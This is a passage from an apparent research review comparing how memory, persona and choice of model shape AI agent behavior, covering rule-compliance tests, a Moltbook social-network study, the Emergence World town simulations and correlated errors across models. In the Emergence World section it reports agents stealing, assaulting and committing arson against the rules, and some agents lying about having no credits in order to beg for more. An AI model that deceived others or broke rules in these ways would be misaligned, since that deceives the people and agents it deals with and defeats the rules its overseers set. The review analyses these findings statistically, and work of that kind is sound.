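Reloading the same text changed compliance by less than one point on every model, which is within chance variation. The persona and memory moved Gemma from the lowest compliance rate to the highest but had no measurable effect on the other two models. Kang and colleagues conclude that the effect of stored text depends on the model that reads it.

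Finding a significant effect on one model but not on another doesn't prove that the effects differ, but the published intervals allow a rough check. Gemma's effect was 6.0 points larger than GLM's, with a standard error of about 1.9, so this difference is probably real. The gap between Gemma and DeepSeek was 4.6 points, with a standard error of about 2.2, which is borderline.

Stored text mattered more for Gemma than the choice of model. Removing it changed compliance by 5.8 points, while replacing Gemma with GLM changed it by 3.3. The choice of model mattered more for GLM. These differences are small partly because every compliance rate was above 91 percent, but the persona and memory cut Gemma's violation rate by two thirds, from 8.8 to 2.9 percent.

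GLM and DeepSeek complied at nearly the same rate when they had the same persona and memory, but they were just as similar without that stored text. Their similarity therefore doesn't support Kang and colleagues' suggestion that some pairs of models are compatible enough for stored text to carry an agent's identity from one to the other.

Asking the agents about themselves would not have revealed any of this. Every agent expressed strong commitment to the rules in every run, with or without the persona and memory, and average scores were at least 4.90 out of 5. The note about the changed system did not significantly affect compliance.

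The experiment compares one memory with no memory, so it omits the comparison that matters most for copies, which is between two different memories. A copy that remembered giving in to a manager might behave very differently from one that remembered refusing, and the gap could be larger than any in the table. The researchers also wrote the memory themselves and always supplied it together with the persona.

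Memories that agents write for themselves may transfer less consistently between models. Kang and colleagues cite an experiment by Goyal and Ray, who moved four kinds of memory to an upgraded model. Records with a fixed format transferred reliably, but with free-text summaries, accuracy rose or fell by 9 to 13 points depending on the direction of the move. Most of the notes discussed in this report are free text, so a copy's notes could have a different effect on a model that did not write them.

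### Thirteen agents on Moltbook

For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week in a more natural setting, Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. A control agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash with the default files. Four agents differed from it in personality, four in model, and four in their operating rules, which set how freely they could act and whether they kept a memory. The table shows the range within each group.

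| What varied | Words per message | Questions (%) | Contradictions (%) | Communities joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 9–261 | 0–23.4 | 3.2–32.7 | 4–9 |
| Model | 96–216 | 0–2.6 | 13.6–20.2 | 1–6 |
| Rules and memory | 66–93 | 5.0–18.6 | 4.8–7.0 | 4–11 |
| Control agent | 92 | 7.8 | 10.8 | 8 |

Each percentage is the number of question marks, or of phrases such as "I disagree" and "however", divided by the number of sentences. Wilson and colleagues conclude that personality has the strongest influence, mainly because message length varied by a factor of 28 in that group. Including the control, message length varied by a factor of 2.3 between models and 1.4 between sets of rules.

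The personality files specified much of this variation. The agent with nine-word messages was told to prefer one precise sentence to a paragraph and never to ask questions, while the agent with the longest messages was told to unpack every idea fully. The factor of 28 therefore measures how well Gemini follows extreme style instructions. Milder personalities would have produced a smaller range, perhaps smaller than the range between models.

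The groups also received different prompts at the start of each session. The researchers told the control and personality agents to engage according to their personality, the model agents just to engage, and the four agents in the rules group to engage according to their rules. All four contradicted others less than the control did, regardless of their freedom and memory. The prompt or the extra rules could explain this.

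#### With and without memory

The rules group forms its own small table, in which memory is one of two factors. The numbers refer to the communities each agent took part in.

| | Memory | No memory |
|---|---|---|
| Acts freely | 8 | 5 |
| Acts cautiously | 4 | 11 |

The cautious agent without memory joined the most communities of all thirteen agents. Wilson and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory can't become attached to particular communities. This fits the cautious pair, but in the free pair the agent without memory joined fewer communities. Memory may have opposite effects on free and cautious agents, or the differences may be due to chance.

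The study can't distinguish these explanations because it had only one agent per setting. Each agent's roughly 400 sessions were part of a single history. A friendly reply on the first day could have kept an agent in the same community all week, and measuring the effect of such accidents would have required a second agent with the same files. The agents without memory files may also have kept some memory, since OpenClaw maintained a continuing session for each agent that could have left earlier conversation in its context.

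### Five towns of ten agents

The largest reported differences between models come from *Emergence World*, a simulation by the company Emergence AI. Ten agents lived in each of five towns for 15 days. They had to earn energy to survive, and they could vote on laws and trade credits. They could also steal, punch each other and set fire to buildings, although the rules prohibited it. Each town had the same ten roles, such as engineer and risk researcher, and every agent began with an empty memory. Four towns ran on one model each, and the fifth used a mixture.

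The company's own account of *Emergence World* gives these results:

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead in about 4 days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, all dead within 7 days | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |

The paper on *Emergence World* counts 237 crimes in the mixed town and doesn't explain why this differs from the other count. The two counts may cover different runs or different kinds of acts.

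#### One published run per town

The ten agents in a town influence one another, so they don't count as ten independent tests of a model. One early punch could lead to revenge and then to a long feud. In Qi and Guan's traffic simulation, runs with the same setup ended in either smooth traffic or stop-and-go waves. If two models had been compared there with one run each, a chance difference could have looked like a difference between the models.

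Emergence AI states that it ran every configuration several times, and that the numbers varied but the general outcome was consistent. If so, the evidence that the models differ is much stronger than a single run of each would provide. If a town's survival were a coin toss, three runs of one model would all end the same way a quarter of the time, but all four models would each have three matching runs only once in 256 tries. However, the company published figures for only one run per town and doesn't state how many others there were, so readers can't tell whether Gemini's 683 crimes were typical.

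How the towns rank also depends on which behavior is counted. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none when it had some, according to the records. The Grok town had four such cases, but it lasted about four days, so both towns averaged roughly one a day.

#### Copies in the mixed town

In the mixed town, copies of the same model committed crimes at very different rates. Of the three agents that ran on Gemini, Flora committed 114 crimes (7.8 percent of its actions), Mira 102 (3.1 percent) and Anchor three (0.6 percent). The Grok and GPT-5-mini agents averaged 0.4 and 0.5 percent, so Anchor's crime rate was much closer to theirs than to Flora's.

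The paper argues that crime rates depended on the model rather than the role, since a risk researcher committed crimes in 0.07 percent of its actions when running on Claude and 3.6 percent when running on Grok. But those two agents lived in different towns, and crime rates also differed among the Gemini agents, so the model alone doesn't determine the rate. The Gemini agents' separate histories could have caused their differences, but so could their roles and the agents they dealt with.

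The Claude agents attracted the most attention. The company writes that they were peaceful among themselves but used coercive tactics in the mixed town. That town had two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely. Three of their 8,168 actions were crimes, all committed by Kade.

Three crimes by one agent are little evidence of a change, because they may be connected. Suppose Claude agents are equally law-abiding in both towns, and the ten in the Claude town were each as active as the two in the mixed town. Any one crime by a Claude agent would then have a one in six chance of occurring in the mixed town. If the three crimes were independent, the chance of all three occurring there would be one in 216, which would suggest a real change. If they were part of a single dispute, the chance would be one in six, which is unremarkable.

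Grok's agents changed far more, and in the opposite direction. Crimes made up 4.6 percent of their actions in their own town and 0.4 percent in the mixed town. This change was larger than the gap between Grok and Claude in the mixed town. The paper suggests that law-abiding neighbors restrained them, although the Grok agents may also have had fewer fights to join.

If such changes are real, testing a model only with its own copies can be misleading about how it will behave with other agents. For example, a shop that has only seen its returns agent be honest with copies of itself would not know how the agent responds when a courier company's agent lies to it first.

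Kade in the mixed town and the risk researcher in the Claude town are also copies with the same role and different histories. An experimenter could test whether Kade itself had changed, rather than just its circumstances, by moving it into the Claude town with its memories intact. If it committed more crimes there than a fresh copy, the change would be due to its memories. If it behaved like the others, its neighbors in the mixed town would have been the likely cause of its earlier behavior.

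### Differences in style and differences in mistakes

To catch another agent's mistakes, an agent needs to fail on different claims. Two agents whose answers differ in tone or length may still fail on the same ones. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) therefore measures separately whether models fail on the same questions and whether they spread their choices differently over the possible answers.

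The first measure is based on a statistic called Yule's Q. If two agents are both right on N₁₁ claims and both wrong on N₀₀, and exactly one of them is right on the remaining N₁₀ + N₀₁, then

Q = (N₁₁N₀₀ − N₁₀N₀₁) / (N₁₁N₀₀ + N₁₀N₀₁)

Two agents can differ in tone whether or not they make the same mistakes. Suppose a curt agent and a chatty one each decide 100 claims and get 80 right. If they share 16 of their 20 mistakes, Q is 0.97, and the second agent is right on only four of the 20 claims the first gets wrong. If they share only four, the number expected by chance, Q is 0, and the second agent is right on 16 of those 20 claims.

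### How alike distinct models are

#### Shared wrong answers

Different models make the same mistakes surprisingly often. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions both got wrong, since two accurate models will agree on most questions anyway.

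On the Stanford questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random wrong answers. On the Hugging Face questions, which mostly had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Two models from the same company agreed more than other pairs, by 6.6 points on the Hugging Face questions and 2.2 on the Stanford ones.

On the Stanford questions, accuracy mattered more than which company built the models. When both models in a pair were wrong, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often than two average models did. Kim and colleagues conclude that better models are becoming more alike even when different companies build them. The questions could explain part of this, because as models improve, a larger share of their remaining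 errors may be on questions with one very tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key.

Models can often agree on a wrong answer because it is tempting, without being similar in any deeper way. If each model independently chose the most tempting of three wrong answers 75 percent of the time, two models would give the same answer on about 60 percent of the questions they both got wrong. The effect on a vote is the same whatever the reason for the agreement, because adding voters who choose the same wrong answer doesn't help.

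*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared mistakes make a majority vote less accurate. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, although the best single model was right on 90.5 percent and at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Weak models also lowered the vote's accuracy, but if the 15 had made independent mistakes, the majority would have outvoted most of those mistakes.

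Different models also make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula for correlated answers, the three models together were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

The correlation may depend on the task. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) compared models on four optimization problems, such as finding a short route through 100 cities. Correlations between their scores ranged from −0.45 to 0.50. The paper's other comparisons use 15 runs per method. If these correlations also use 15 runs, none of them differs reliably from zero.

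#### Similar answers to open questions

*Correlated Errors* uses questions with right and wrong answers, while *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) uses open-ended requests that people had really made and compares answers both within one model and between models. It argues that language models give strikingly similar answers to such requests, and that this threatens human creativity in the long term. In its best-known example, models were given the request "Write a metaphor involving time", and the paper reports that their answers fell into only two clusters.

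Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reexamined this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Several methods, including labeling each metaphor by what it compares time to, contradicted the claim that the answers form two clusters. The researchers also objected to the baseline in *Artificial Hivemind*, which compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated ones. Any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe. Against a stricter baseline, much, but not all, of the similarity disappeared.

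The most relevant finding for copies is that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, although the original paper had argued that only changes to training would solve the problem. Different memories can probably make answers more varied too, since memories and prompts both reach the model through its context. But an open-ended request has no wrong answer, so these results can't show whether different memories would make copies get different claims wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

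### Teams of copies and teams of models

For estimates of rough quantities, replacing copies with different models helps only a little. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports error correlations of 0.906 within a model and 0.591 between models. At those correlations, thirty answers from different models would be worth 1.65 independent answers, compared with 1.1 for thirty from one model.

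If errors have about the same variance in every model, these correlations split that variance into three parts. About 59 percent is common to different models, 32 percent is specific to one model but common to all its answers, and 9 percent changes from one answer to the next. Averaging answers from different models can reduce the last two parts, but averaging answers from identical copies can reduce only the 9 percent.

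To make the copies different, separate memories would have to change errors the copies now share. Some models' runs in the study used different versions of the prompt, which gives a small hint of how much context can affect errors. In six models, the differences between runs accounted for up to 11 percent of the error variance. A month of notes might have a larger effect than a reworded prompt, especially on questions the notes cover.

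*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested teams of slightly different copies on interpreting their teammates in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Half the copies in each team received swapped labels, which stopped the copies from all sharing the same default answer. These teams still did worse in all 12 comparisons than agents with independent errors would have, although the gap was significant in only three.

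The study also included teams of three different models, and variety did not make up for lower ability. In a task where a wrong decision could do harm, copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better than inaction at all three levels of harm. The mixed team and the copies of the smaller Haiku model did better than inaction only when the harm was zero.

Swapped labels are a much smaller difference than separate memories. A search found no 2026 study that compares how independently teammates fail when they are copies with different memories or personas and when they are different models, though such a study may exist. Ganesh and colleagues' results with code reviewers suggest that different instructions alone don't guarantee better coverage.

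Four teams of three returns agents would be enough for a first test. In two teams, all three agents would run on the same model, and in the other two, each agent would run on a different model. Within each pair, one team would share a memory and the other would keep three separate memories. Each team would vote on the same new claims, and the experimenter would repeat the test with many sets of models and memories.

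The experimenter should compare the teams' success rates as well as their correlations, because the correlation can fall simply because each copy has become less accurate. If S is the error variance that all members share and V is each member's own, the average of n estimates has an error variance of S + V/n. When S is 0.906 and V is 0.094, a team of thirty has an error variance of 0.909. Suppose misleading notes then add 0.1 to each copy's own variance and leave the shared part unchanged. The correlation falls from 0.906 to 0.82, but the team's error variance rises to 0.912.

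Separate memories improve a team only if they reduce the errors its members share. Every model on the returns desk might underestimate how often a small local courier breaks lamps, because none of their training data covered it. Adding a fourth or fifth model would not fix this, but a copy that has handled 200 of that courier's parcels could correct the estimate.
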